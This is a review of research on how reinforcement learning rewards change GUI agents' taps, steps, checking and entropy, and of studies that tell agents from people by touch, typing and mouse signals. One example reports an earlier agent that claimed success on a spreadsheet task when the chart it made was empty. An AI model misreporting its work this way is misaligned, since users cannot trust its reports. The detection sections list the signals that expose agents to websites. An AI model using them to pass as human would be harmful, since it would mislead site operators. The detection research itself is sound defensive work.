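Rewards for finishing a task give an agent little information about where on a button to tap. Many developers train tapping accuracy separately, on single screenshots that each come with an instruction and a known target.

The simplest reward is 1 if the chosen point falls inside the target's rectangle and 0 otherwise. A tap at the centre of a button earns the same as one two pixels inside its edge, so the reward does not directly favour any position within the button. But if the model's aim is uncertain, taps near the middle are less likely to miss, so training can still shift taps somewhat towards the centre.

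Another method compares the tap with a demonstrated one. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) counts two taps as the same if they differ by no more than 5% of the screen's width and 5% of its height. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, that allows a difference of up to 54 pixels horizontally and 120 vertically. Every tap within that window earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't narrow the spread of taps there. It can also reward a wrong tap. If the rows in the alarm list are 200 pixels high and the demonstrator tapped the middle of the 7:00 row, a tap 110 pixels lower lands on the next alarm and still earns full credit.

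Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, use a score that peaks at the centre of the target and falls away smoothly:

R = exp( −½ · [ (Δx / σ_x)² + (Δy / σ_y)² ] )

Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, and σ_x and σ_y are half the target's width and height. On a button 200 pixels wide and 100 high, a tap scores 1 in the centre, 0.88 halfway to the right-hand edge, 0.61 on that edge and 0.37 on a corner. The model outputs a rectangle whose centre serves as the tap, and a second term rewards overlap between this rectangle and the target.

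Tang and colleagues justify the reward's shape with human data. In Android in the Wild, a large dataset of recorded phone use, they found that people's taps follow a roughly Gaussian distribution around the centres of targets, with a fitted standard deviation of 0.429. They present the reward as aligned with this natural behaviour, but they chose the reward's width by testing which setting gave the highest benchmark accuracy.

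A reward shaped like the human distribution doesn't make the model reproduce that distribution. The model has none of the noise that scatters people's taps, so its best choice is the exact centre every time. The KL penalty preserves only a little spread at the β of 0.04 that Tang and colleagues used. If the reference policy spread its taps evenly around the centre, the penalised optimum for the formula above would have a standard deviation of about 0.2σ, or 20 pixels horizontally on the 200-pixel-wide button, where σ_x is 100. The overlap term would narrow the spread further, as would GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the remaining differences in reward as the taps converge. To reproduce the human spread, a developer would have to reward the variation across many taps together, because a score for a single tap doesn't measure how varied the others were.

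The experiments measured accuracy and distance from the target's centre, but not how spread out the taps were. On ten difficult examples that the model initially got wrong, the average distance fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels with the Gaussian reward, while it fluctuated between 200 and 400 pixels with 1-or-0 rewards. At such distances, the model was mostly still learning which element to choose. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark for locating interface elements, was 93.3% with the Gaussian reward and 87.4% with the simple inside-the-rectangle reward.

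In another test, they gave the Gaussian score only for taps inside the target. Accuracy was 88.4%, only one point above the result with the simple reward, so most of the gain came from partial credit for near misses. A developer could keep that credit but make the score flat inside the target, which would probably preserve much of the accuracy without pulling every tap to the centre.

Settings outside RL can also remove the spread in tap positions. In testing, Tang and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable output, so it taps the same point each time it sees an identical screen. MobileRL's model outputs the rectangle of an interface element instead of a point, and the harness has to turn that rectangle into a tap. RL can therefore change which element the agent taps, but not where within it the tap lands.

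### Matching a step or finishing the task

With a step-matching reward, the model sees one screen from a recorded demonstration and is scored on how well its next action matches the recorded one. Chai and colleagues give 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Hu, Cheng and colleagues give nothing if the type of action is wrong and partial credit if it is right. For a tap, the credit depends on the distance from the recorded point. Their reward also depends on whether the action agrees with the model's written reasoning.

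Step matching keeps an agent closer to the demonstrations than a reward for finishing the task does. It gives nothing for a different action, even one that would also have worked, while a reward for finishing accepts any route to the right result. But step-matching RL also favours the most common human choice and tends to eliminate the others. Suppose again that 30% of demonstrators search for a setting and 70% use the menus. An agent that copies this mix matches a randomly chosen demonstrator 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always uses the menus matches 70% of the time and so earns more reward. Supervised fine-tuning trains an agent to reproduce the whole mix, so of the three methods it should stay closest to how a group of people behaves.

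MobileRL offers some evidence on the effect of rewarding task completion. Xu and colleagues tested both of their agents on 8,444 steps from AndroidControl before and after RL, which used no AndroidControl data. When the agents saw only the overall goal, agreement with the demonstrated next step fell from 77.5% to 73.9% for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 72.8% to 71.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When they also received an instruction for the current step, agreement fell less, from 95.9% to 94.3% for the larger model and from 91.9% to 91.4% for the smaller one. During the same stage of training, their success rates on AndroidWorld rose by 14 and 15 points.

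The agents may have begun to prefer other valid routes, which would explain the drop. It was larger when they had to choose the next step themselves, which supports this explanation. But some of the drop may be ordinary forgetting, since the RL stage used different tasks. The changes are also small, and both agents still agreed with most demonstrated steps after RL.

Step matching is also practical for developers because each attempt needs only one action, so they don't have to run an app through a whole task. Chai and colleagues compared the methods on a 4-billion-parameter model, using the same demonstrations for fine-tuning and step matching. The table shows average success over four attempts on tasks kept out of training: 128 phone tasks in MobileGym and 60 computer tasks in CUA-Gym-Hub.

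| Training | Phone tasks | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| Step-matching RL only | 48.8% | 52.1% |
| Task-completion RL only | 47.7% | 45.8% |
| Step matching, then mixed training | 50.2% | 57.9% |

Step matching alone did at least as well as task-completion RL alone, so staying close to demonstrations didn't reduce success in this experiment. The best method began with step matching and moved towards completing whole tasks as the agent became more reliable. By the end, complete attempts made up more than 80% of its training. The demonstrations came from two AI models, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-6 Astra, so none of this training kept the agent's behaviour close to people's.

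Chai and colleagues' way of choosing practice screens may reduce variety further. They sample eight actions on each screen, calculate the chance that two of them differ, and train on the screen if that chance is above 45%. For example, a screen where five samples choose search and three choose the menus scores 54%. The method therefore selects screens where the agent still behaves in more than one way, and training then rewards only the demonstrator's choice. The disagreement score could also directly measure how varied an agent's actions are, which token entropy doesn't, but the team uses it only to select screens.

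*UI-Mem* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the agent both for finishing the task and for the share of subtasks it completes from a reference workflow. For an email, these subtasks might be opening the mail app, selecting a recipient, typing the message and sending it. The reward doesn't prescribe individual taps, but an agent that skips a listed subtask loses credit even if it finishes the task. The system extracts its workflows from the agent's own successful attempts and updates them as training continues, so the reward encourages the agent to repeat what has worked for it before rather than follow a human routine.

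### What each reward term favours

The table separates effects that researchers measured in the agent's behaviour from those inferred only from the form of the reward. A higher success rate doesn't count as a measurement of the behaviour listed.

| Reward term | Behaviour it favours | Evidence for that effect |
|---|---|---|
| Success only, under GRPO | Routes that succeed more often than the agent's other attempts, including any harmless detours | Inferred |
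| Shortest success divided by own length (Xu and colleagues) | Fewer steps than the agent's other successes | Measured against training without the term, but not against people |
| Reward that decays with length (Shi and colleagues) | Fewer steps in successful attempts | Inferred |
| Larger penalty for early failure (Shi and colleagues) | Longer attempts before giving up | Inferred |
| Any point inside the target | No preference within the target, except to avoid misses | Inferred |
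| Tap within 5% of the demonstrated one (Chai and colleagues) | No preference within a window around the demonstrator's tap | Inferred |
| Score that peaks at the centre (Tang and colleagues) | Taps close to the centre, with little spread | Distance to the centre measured on ten hard examples; spread inferred |
| Match with the demonstrated step (Chai and colleagues) | The demonstrators' most common action on each screen | Inferred |
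| Subtasks of a reference workflow (Xiao and colleagues) | The same subtasks as in earlier successes, with the taps left free | Inferred |

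## Actions before and after reinforcement learning

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* has the most detailed comparison of a GUI agent's actions before and after RL. The MAI-UI team examined the model's two RL stages separately: action RL, which scores single actions, and online RL, which scores complete attempts.

### Repeated mistakes and rare actions

For action RL, the team found mistakes the model made across many apps, collected screens that triggered them, and trained the model to choose better actions on those screens. The team then tested five kinds of mistake separately.

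| Mistake that the tasks tend to provoke | Success before action RL | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a similar-looking element | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| Misreading an order or ranking | 76.6% | 80.4% |
| Handling too few or too many items | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| Stopping before the final step, such as Save | 81.0% | 86.2% |
| Repeating actions that achieve nothing | 72.9% | 82.4% |

The largest gain, 9.5 points, was on tasks where agents tend to get stuck in loops, such as those with many similar items or long scrolling pages. In one example, the agent had to create an invitation link on the social network Mastodon. Before action RL, it kept clicking the share icon on the account page until it ran out of steps. After action RL, it identified the page as the wrong one, switched to Mastodon's web interface and found the invitation settings.

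Removing such loops may well make an agent act more like a person. Someone who clicks an icon several times without result usually tries something else, so dozens of identical clicks would look odd in a website's records. But this is an inference, because the team measured the agent's success on these tasks, not how often it repeated itself. People also click unresponsive buttons more than once, and action RL's penalty for repetition isn't based on how often they do. An agent trained never to repeat a click could end up less like people than one that gives up after three or four clicks.

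The gain may also not require RL. Action RL added both new training examples and a new way of learning from them, and the team doesn't report results for a version fine-tuned on the same examples. Other systems handle loops in the harness. Favreau and colleagues' loop detector triggered in 22 of 232 runs, and removing it had no measurable effect on success.

Action RL also targeted actions that the agent seldom used. These rare actions, such as long presses and questions to the user, made up 19.9% of the original data, and the rest were frequent actions such as clicking, dragging and typing. The team raised the share of rare actions to about 40% of the training examples, and the average reward for them rose 6.4 points, from 71.5% to 77.9%. The reward for frequent actions rose by 4 points, so the extra practice on rare actions doesn't seem to have made the agent worse at frequent ones.

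The 40% describes what the model trained on, not how often the finished agent long-presses or asks questions. The team doesn't report those rates for before or after training. If the agent used to long-press less often than people do, training may have corrected this, or it may have made the agent long-press more often than people do.

### Checking the result

After online RL, the agent checked its work more often. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the share of attempts with at least one check rose by 14.7%, while the share of supposedly finished tasks that were actually wrong fell by 11.2%. (The team writes percentage points as percentages elsewhere, so these changes are probably in points too.)

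One task was to add a chart to a spreadsheet. The earlier model ran a script that counted the charts, found one and reported success, although the chart was empty. The model trained with online RL reopened the file and found that a leftover copy of the application would overwrite the chart. It fixed this, then confirmed that the chart appeared with its data.

Qwen-UI-Agent's reward depends only on success, so a check that catches a mistake increases the expected reward, and an unnecessary check doesn't reduce it if the agent stays within the step limit. MobileRL's shortest-path reward may have discouraged such checks. RL can therefore strengthen or weaken the habit of checking, which careful people have, depending on what developers reward.

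### Where the command-line habit came from

On a computer, Qwen-UI-Agent can run text commands directly as well as click and type. Commands made up 40.7% of the finished model's actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld-v2, a version with longer tasks. The model used at least one command in 92.0% and 98.2% of tasks, respectively. The MAI-UI team attributes part of the difference to OSWorld-v2 having more tasks that suit commands, such as merging files. Most office workers probably use far fewer commands, though the team didn't compare the agent with people.

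The model already leaned towards commands before online RL, which increased the share of clicks and other GUI actions by 6% and the share of attempts that combined commands with GUI actions by 10.6%. The share of attempts in which the agent changed something with a command and then inspected the result on screen rose from 40.2% to 52.4%. In one task, the model before online RL worked only from text extracted from a receipt and recorded a "Cash Out" as income. After online RL, it opened the image, saw that the item was an expense and entered it correctly.

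An agent can use commands only if developers include them in its action space, the list of actions it is allowed to take. OSWorld's standard interface accepts only GUI actions, so the team had to add commands. Supervised fine-tuning then probably made commands common, because the desktop training data mixed them with clicks and the fine-tuned model in the receipt example already relied on commands alone. The underlying model's general coding ability may also have contributed. Action RL may have had some effect too, but the team doesn't report how it changed the share of commands.

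Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ComputerRL*, provide more direct evidence that the action space matters. They gave desktop agents ready-made functions for controlling applications, such as editing a spreadsheet without clicking through its menus. They describe this as a deliberate move from human-centred to machine-oriented interaction. With these functions, GPT-4o's success rate on OSWorld rose from 11.2% to 26.2% without further training. Their own RL-trained agent needed at most a third as many steps as the strongest baselines, which they credit to the combination of functions and GUI actions. Any gap between that agent's short routes and people's is therefore probably due to its action space rather than to RL.

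Commands can also blur the division between model and harness. The MAI-UI team asked Qwen-UI-Agent to play a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. The game moved too fast for the model to decide on each jump separately, so it wrote a program that monitored the screen and pressed the keys, making 50 jumps in 60 seconds. The model thus controlled the timing of individual key presses indirectly, through code. RL could in principle affect input-level behaviour in this way.

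### Steps and time between actions

Action RL reduced Qwen-UI-Agent's reasoning tokens by 21.3% but increased its average number of steps by 8.4%. An increase in steps is to be expected because the training targeted unfinished work and premature stopping. For example, an agent that used to skip the last of three files needs more actions to process all three.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different pattern. ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 also wrote less reasoning per step as RL progressed on GUI tasks, but the number of steps it took on general web tasks fell. The developers suggest it learned to avoid unnecessary exploration. They also used length penalties in some settings and don't separate their effect from that of the rest of training.

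The average number of steps per attempt can fall after RL even if successful routes don't get shorter. Suppose successful attempts always take 15 steps and failed ones always run to a limit of 50. If the success rate rises from 50% to 70%, the average falls from 32.5 to 25.5 steps, although successful attempts still take 15. To measure whether RL shortens routes, researchers need to compare step counts on tasks that the agent completes both before and after training.

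Shorter reasoning also shortens the pauses between an agent's actions, and a website can record those pauses. UI-TARS-2 generated 29.6 tokens a second, so cutting 30 tokens of reasoning would shorten a pause by about a second. RL can therefore change the timing of an agent's actions even when the actions stay the same.

Engineering choices after training can have a similar effect. In the developers' tests, a compressed version of UI-TARS-2, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, cut the average time per interaction round from 4.0 to 2.5 seconds without additional RL. A platform that compared the two versions by their pauses alone might mistake them for different models.

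### Why entropy rises in some runs and falls in others

Several teams also tracked the entropy, or variety, of the model's choices during training. In GUI agents, it doesn't follow one pattern.

UI-TARS-2's entropy often rose during RL on web tasks and browser games, but it fell steadily in a separate run in which the agent could also call system functions (the "GUI-SDK" set-up). Lai and colleagues found that entropy fell and progress stalled after hundreds of training steps. Entropy and reasoning length declined during Qwen-UI-Agent's action RL, so the MAI-UI team added a term that favours higher entropy and limited reasoning length.

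Results also conflict for agents that don't use a graphical interface. Entropy fell in the search agent described in *What Broke & Why*, while *Agent-World* (2026) reports that it rose steadily in two models trained to use many different software tools.

| Training run | What the agent operates | Algorithm | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, web tasks and games | Screens | PPO | Often rises |
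| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, GUI-SDK | Screens and system functions | Not specified for this run | Falls |
| Lai and colleagues | Screens and application functions | Step-level GRPO | Falls |
| *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, action RL | Single actions from recorded or new attempts | Not specified for this stage | Falls, so the team adds a correction |
| *Agent-World* | Software tools | GRPO | Rises |

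The algorithms explain at most part of this. UI-TARS-2 learned with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. Its developers raised the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely choices gain probability faster. When Lai and colleagues tried a higher limit, entropy still fell, though more slowly, and the agent improved more slowly too.

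The KL penalty is an even less likely explanation. Lai and colleagues used one, but the published objective for UI-TARS-2 has none. The penalty should usually help preserve variety, yet entropy fell in Lai and colleagues' run.

Differences between tasks may matter more. UI-TARS-2 practised on 690 websites, where an agent can often reach the same result in several ways. A function call has a stricter format and may leave fewer sensible options. This fits the two runs with functions in which entropy fell, but not *Agent-World*, whose agents called tools, learned with GRPO and still became more varied. Its developers attribute this to continued exploration across diverse environments. None of these teams varied the interface, the algorithm and the range of tasks separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

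The results also depend on when in training researchers measure entropy. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents on a text-based shopping site and on simulated household tasks. Entropy first fell as the agents learned to produce valid actions. It then surged because the model processed good and bad attempts so similarly that training against the bad ones also made good ones less likely. As the attempts became more varied, this interference weakened and entropy fell again, until the attempts were similar enough to start another cycle. A short training run could therefore show a rise, a fall or both.

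Li and colleagues also found that the initial fall in entropy was smaller in models that had already learned the required format. This may help explain why entropy often rose instead in UI-TARS-2, which was trained extensively on GUI tasks before RL.

During the surges that Li and colleagues studied, agents more often repeated sentences and selected product features that weren't on the page, so an agent can become less predictable by making stranger mistakes.

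Success and variety can also change separately. When RL stalled, Lai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on successful attempts collected at different points in its training, a method they call Entropulse. In a test with another model, this fine-tuning barely changed the success rate, from 42.0% to 41.5%, but raised entropy, a measure of variety. A second round of RL then raised success to 45.8%. The extra variety came from earlier versions of the same agent, so there is little reason to expect it to match the variety among people.

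Shorter reasoning can also lower the average entropy across tokens even if the agent's choices stay the same. Suppose each reasoning token has an entropy of 0.4 and each action token 0.1. With 90 reasoning tokens and 10 action tokens, the average is 0.37. If training cuts the reasoning to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.34, although the agent is just as uncertain about every action.

Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, group sampled actions in a way that would avoid this problem. They treat two clicks as the same if they land in the same coarse region of the screen, and two typed texts as the same if they differ only in minor formatting. They argue that online RL narrows an agent's choice of actions by reinforcing the ones it already tends to choose. Their alternative is to search for successful routes, then fine-tune the model on them. The resulting model solved 30.3% of 300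 desktop tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 26.7% for online RL and 22.7% for the starting model. But their search also discards the actions that the model samples least often, so an agent trained without RL may still lose unusual actions.

### The missing test against people

No published study appears to have measured how closely the same GUI model's behaviour matches that of a sample of people both before and after RL. The two closest comparisons do not establish whether RL makes agents behave less like people.

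The UI-TARS-2 report compares fine-tuned and RL-trained models with people on 15 browser games. With human performance set at 100, the average score rose from 44.3 to 59.8 after RL. These scores don't measure whether the agent plays like a person, since two players can get the same score with entirely different moves. A higher score can also be further from the human average. In Shapes, a puzzle game, people averaged 5.42 points, while the agent went from 4.60 to 5.90. Its new score is closer to the human average but above it, so further improvement would widen the gap.

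*Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour more directly, but compared it with an ideal controller. The agent had to drag an object whose response to the cursor varied from task to task. If the object moved twice as far as the cursor, for example, the agent needed to move the cursor only half the remaining distance. The correlation between the agent's adjustments and the ideal ones rose from 0.610 after fine-tuning to 0.803 after RL, and the success rate rose from 41.3% to 92.0%. People may make smaller, more cautious movements while they learn how an object responds. If so, getting closer to the ideal could make the agent behave less like a person.

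Here too, the interface determined what RL could change. Lu and colleagues let the model move the cursor, press the mouse button and release it as separate actions, with a new screenshot after each, so RL could alter the series of movements within a drag. RL can't do this when the model supplies only the start and end points.

The reports show that training stages that include RL can change how often an agent checks its work, how many steps it takes and how it mixes clicks with commands, but not whether these changes make the agent act more like a person. For example, if Qwen-UI-Agent averaged 10 steps before action RL, the 8.4% increase would bring it to about 10.8. That would be closer to the human number if people take 12 steps, but further from it if they take 8.

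A direct test would run the same model just before and just after RL, on the same tasks and in the same harness, and compare both versions with recordings of people doing those tasks. It would also need a third version, fine-tuned on the same new examples without RL, to separate the effect of RL from that of the data. Some of the materials already exist. The UI-TARS-2 developers recorded experts demonstrating complex tasks and novices working through unfamiliar ones by trial and error, but they used those recordings to train the agent.

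## Taps, swipes, typing and scrolling compared with people's

Without a study that compares the same model with people before and after RL, the best evidence on taps, swipes, typing and scrolling comes from comparing finished agents with people. Two teams have done this under controlled conditions, one on a phone and the other on a website. Both could detect the agents almost perfectly, mostly from parts of an action that the model doesn't control.

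### Touches recorded on one phone

In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded people and agents using 21 apps for social media, shopping, video, travel, and office work and learning. All the recordings came from the same phone, a Xiaomi Mi Max 2, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by telling a real device from an emulator.

The people came from four groups (young men, young women, middle-aged people and elderly people) and made 8,182 taps and 3,341 swipes. The five agent set-ups made 6,450 taps and 1,174 swipes. Three used models trained to operate GUIs: UI-TARS (the predecessor of UI-TARS-2), AgentCPM and AutoGLM. The other two used Mobile-Agent-E, a harness that prompts a general-purpose model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

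The team described each swipe with 24 features taken from earlier research on recognising phone owners by touch. The features cover the swipe's start and end points, direction, length, duration, speed, acceleration and departure from a straight line. The table shows results for the unmodified agents. Each accuracy range covers the five groups of apps, and guessing at random would give 50%.

| Measurement | People | Agents | Accuracy of a detector that uses only this |
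|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a tap | Mostly 50–100 ms | Close to zero | 98–100% |
| Largest departure of a swipe from a straight line | Varies widely | Close to zero | 99–100% |
| Pause between actions | Usually short, occasionally long | 5–10 seconds for UI-TARS, 50–80 seconds for Mobile-Agent-E | 80–92% |

People's swipes curve slightly and have small irregularities, while the agents' swipes were straight lines. Two classifiers were trained on all 24 swipe features to distinguish the agents' swipes from people's. A support vector machine, which fits a boundary between two classes, was 98–99% accurate. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was at least 99.5% accurate in every group of apps.

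The features that a model can influence were much weaker signals. On their own, a swipe's start and end coordinates, direction and end-to-end distance gave accuracies between 51% and 89%, depending on the feature and the apps. In the office and learning apps, the start and end coordinates were barely more accurate than chance.

These single-feature tests used one cut-off per feature, so they may have missed differences in how spread out the values were. For example, if agents always started a swipe in the middle of the screen and people started equally often to the left and right of it, no single cut-off could be more than 75% accurate. Even so, the shape of the path distinguished these agents from people more reliably than where they swiped.

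Zhu and colleagues also tested altered versions of the agents' behaviour. Some changes reduced task success only slightly, but in one condition success on travel tasks fell from 75% to 15%.

### Why the phone study doesn't isolate RL

XGBoost labelled every test swipe correctly in four of the five groups of apps, so it must have detected swipes from both the GUI-trained models and the general models that were only prompted through the harness. An agent's swipes can therefore be easy to detect even if its model wasn't trained specifically to operate GUIs.

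The study can't show whether RL made detection easier or harder. AgentCPM's developers used reinforcement fine-tuning, but the study doesn't include a version of the model from before that stage. The five set-ups also differ in their models, training data and harnesses. GPT-4o and Claude can't serve as a comparison group without RL either, because developers commonly use RL in other parts of a general model's training.

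As in Schmid's phone system, the models in UI-TARS, AutoGLM and Mobile-Agent-E output only a point for a tap and two points for a swipe (or, for UI-TARS's scroll action, a point and a direction). They don't set a swipe's path or an ordinary tap's duration, so training couldn't make their swipes curve or those taps last longer.

AgentCPM is a partial exception because its format has a field for an action's duration, which is 200 milliseconds by default. The agents' taps still lasted almost no time, so the harness probably didn't apply this value to them.

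The pauses instead come from waiting for the model, and the harness determines how many times the agent waits. Mobile-Agent-E prompts the model separately to choose an action, check the result, note useful information and update a record of progress, while UI-TARS writes a short plan and an action in one answer. The extra prompts probably explain much of the difference between pauses of 5–10 seconds and 50–80 seconds. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so pauses this long may not be typical of current agents.

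RL can shorten these pauses if it shortens the model's reasoning, as it did for Qwen-UI-Agent and UI-TARS-2. Since these phone agents paused for much longer than people usually do, shorter pauses would make their timing more human-like.

### Seven agents on a test website

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded visitors' key presses, scrolling and mouse events. They tested five commercial agents (ChatGPT Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Manus) and two open-source ones (Browser Use and Skyvern). Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards, and summarising a forum discussion in a reply. Fifty-six undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers.

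The team trained XGBoost classifiers to decide whether a visitor was a person or one of the seven agents and, if it was an agent, which one. The classifier that used 50 behavioural features had an F1 above 0.99. The one that used 418 browser attributes, such as installed fonts and screen size, reached only about 0.82. It confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude because they sometimes had identical browser attributes when they ran on the same computer.

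Typing was one of the clearest differences:

| Visitor | How it usually entered text | Average gap between keys | Average time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Typing | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | Typing short texts; inserting most of a long one at once | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Browser Use | Typing | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Manus | Typing | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Claude | Filling the field directly; typing when told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
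| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with a keyboard shortcut | – | 66.6 ms |
| Comet | Pasting | – | 3.0 ms (shortcut keys only) |
| Atlas | Pasting | – | – |

At these speeds, Browser Use enters about 65 characters a second. The four agents that typed were also far more regular than the students. For each agent, the standard deviations of the gaps between keys and the length of key presses were below 1 millisecond, compared with 79 and 27 milliseconds for the students. Manus was fairly close to the students in how long it held keys down, at roughly half their time, but its gaps between keys were nearly a hundred times shorter.

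Some of the agents' similarities to people were superficial. The delete key accounted for 7% of Manus's key presses and 2% of Skyvern's, and the students used backspace and delete at comparable rates. But Manus pressed delete before filling a field, apparently to clear it. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted all of it and typed something with the same meaning, perhaps because it was trying several versions that the model had written. The students presumably deleted text mainly to fix mistakes or rephrase it. A detector that only counted deletions would miss these differences.

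The agents scrolled in discrete jumps, while people scroll continuously. Skyvern and Manus often jumped directly to the element they needed, while Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down the page in shorter bursts. Browser Use did both. On average, the students' scrolls covered more distance and lasted longer than most agents' scrolls, but ChatGPT Agent's exceeded the students' on both measures.

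Mouse movement distinguished the students from every agent. The students' pointers produced a continuous stream of positions between clicks, while each agent's produced a single movement event at the click location, followed immediately by the press and release.

The team also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots on the website. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, but Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The other six completed their tasks. This comparison favours FP-Agent because it had learned from recordings of the same agents doing the same tasks. Cloudflare's free controls mainly target AI crawlers and other known bots, so the result doesn't show how well its paid services would perform.

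### Harness code, model delay or the model's choice

The source code of the two open-source agents shows that the harness directly caused some of the web differences. The cause of the others is less certain.

| Difference on the website | Likely main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, regular typing | Harness | Skyvern's code sets a gap of 10 ms, and the website measured 9.5 ms |
| Inserting or pasting text | Harness, sometimes with a choice by the model | Skyvern's code types only the last 20 characters of a long text; Claude changed its method when told to type |
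| Extra changes to text fields | Harness | Browser Use's code clears each field before filling it |
| Scrolling directly to an element | Harness | Skyvern uses the default scrolling of Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers |
| Scrolling in several bursts | Harness and model | The agent probably inspects each part of the page before the model decides whether to continue |
| No pointer movement between clicks | Harness | All seven agents produced the same pattern |

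Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found further evidence for the last explanation. They recorded Claude operating Chrome through Playwright in 1,025 sessions. The pattern that distinguished the agent came from Playwright, which doesn't produce the stream of pointer and scroll-wheel events that a physical mouse does. They had expected the agent's cycle of pausing, reasoning and acting to distinguish it, but concluded that the signal they found was not evidence of reasoning. Their human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs rather than doing the agents' ten web tasks, but this mismatch doesn't affect which events Playwright produces.

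The browser can also change the timings a website records. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the website measured average gaps of 5.3 milliseconds and average holds of 10.2 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues think the browser fell behind while displaying the text, then processed the waiting key events in bursts. The same agent might therefore have a different typing rhythm on a slower or faster computer.

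Claude's typing is the best example of a model choosing how to enter text. In the forum task, the team told every agent to type its reply rather than paste it. Claude switched from filling the field directly to pressing individual keys, while Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet kept pasting. Their harnesses may not have offered a way to type, or their models may not have followed the instruction. If a harness offers both methods, RL could change how often the model uses each.

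Model delay contributed little or nothing to FP-Agent's near-perfect score, because none of its 50 behavioural features measures the pause between one action and the next. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested timing on its own with six agents, 30 people and three traditional web crawlers. A classifier that used only the timing of visitors' requests to the website identified 86% of the visits correctly. It was worst at recognising people, with an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.72 to 0.95 for the agents. Some agents' pauses were distinctive, but people's timing was too irregular to identify them reliably.

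Behaviour in the browser was much more informative. Kang and colleagues recorded 108 features of it while each agent visited a test site 30 times and each person visited once. From these features alone, a classifier correctly identified every agent visit and every person. Three of the agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences between their harnesses alone were enough to tell them apart.

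Several of Kang and colleagues' results differ from Wang and colleagues' findings for agents with the same names. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Claude and ChatGPT entered text one character at a time, while Skyvern filled fields with almost no key presses. At least for Claude, the two teams used different products. Wang and colleagues tested the Chrome extension, while Kang and colleagues used Anthropic's computer-use tool, which works from screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard commands. The way Claude types therefore depends on which harness it is using.

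Kang and colleagues also recorded pointer movement between clicks for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, typically totalling more than 150 pixels on the first type of page. This total doesn't show whether these agents moved the mouse more like people than the seven agents in FP-Agent did, because a pointer that jumps 150 pixels covers the same distance as one that glides there.

### Do agents aim at the centre?

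Of these behaviours, where an agent taps within a button seems the most likely to be affected by training for accuracy. In many systems the model chooses the exact point, and developers often reward it for hitting the target. Zhu and colleagues write that agents aim at the centres of interface elements, whereas people's touches vary naturally.

Their measurements don't test this claim, because the coordinates they analysed show where on the screen a swipe began and ended, not where a tap landed within a button. Many swipes scroll a page and aren't aimed at a particular button. FP-Agent doesn't test the claim either, because none of its behavioural features records where in an element a click landed.

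People also tend to tap near the centre of a target. In the phone recordings that Tang and colleagues used, the average tap was only slightly off-centre. An earlier model of touch treats tap positions as a bell curve, and *Skewed Dual Normal Distribution Model* (2026) extends it by making the curve lopsided when the target is close to the edge of the screen. So if agents and people differ, they probably differ more in how widely their taps spread, or in how they tap near an edge, than in their average tap position.

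Even a moderate difference in the spread of taps could help distinguish an agent from a person. In an invented example, taps on a button are centred on the same point for both, but their standard deviation in each direction is 20 pixels for people and 10 for the agent. The best possible detector would be right about 74% of the time from one tap and about 98% from ten independent taps. But if the agent misjudged positions enough to give its taps the same spread as people's, their distance from the centre could not be used to tell the two apart.

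Even if agents' clicks cluster more tightly than people's, RL isn't the only possible cause. Some RL rewards are highest at the target's exact centre. *GUI-AC* (2026), a method for continuing to train GUI agents, uses one like Tang and colleagues'. But developers can get a similar result by asking for it in the prompt. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) reproduces the prompts for several GUI models. EvoCUA is told to click with the "cursor tip in the center of the element", and UI-Venus-1.5 is asked for the target's centre point. UI-TARS-1.5 is given no such instruction.

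Supervised fine-tuning could also teach a model to aim at the centre of a target, without any RL. Training examples often mark each target with a rectangle. The model may learn to predict that rectangle, and the harness may then tap its middle.

It is plausible that training makes agents aim for the centre of a button, but none of these studies measured how far taps landed from the centre, relative to the button's size, before and after RL.

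### Who the people were

The human samples in these studies were small or narrow. Zhu and colleagues report how many touches each group made but not how many people took part. In their data, young men made 62% of the taps and 65% of the swipes, while elderly people made 8% and 5%. Wang and colleagues recruited all their participants from one university and gave them course credit. Kang and colleagues had 30 participants, who used a researcher's laptop.

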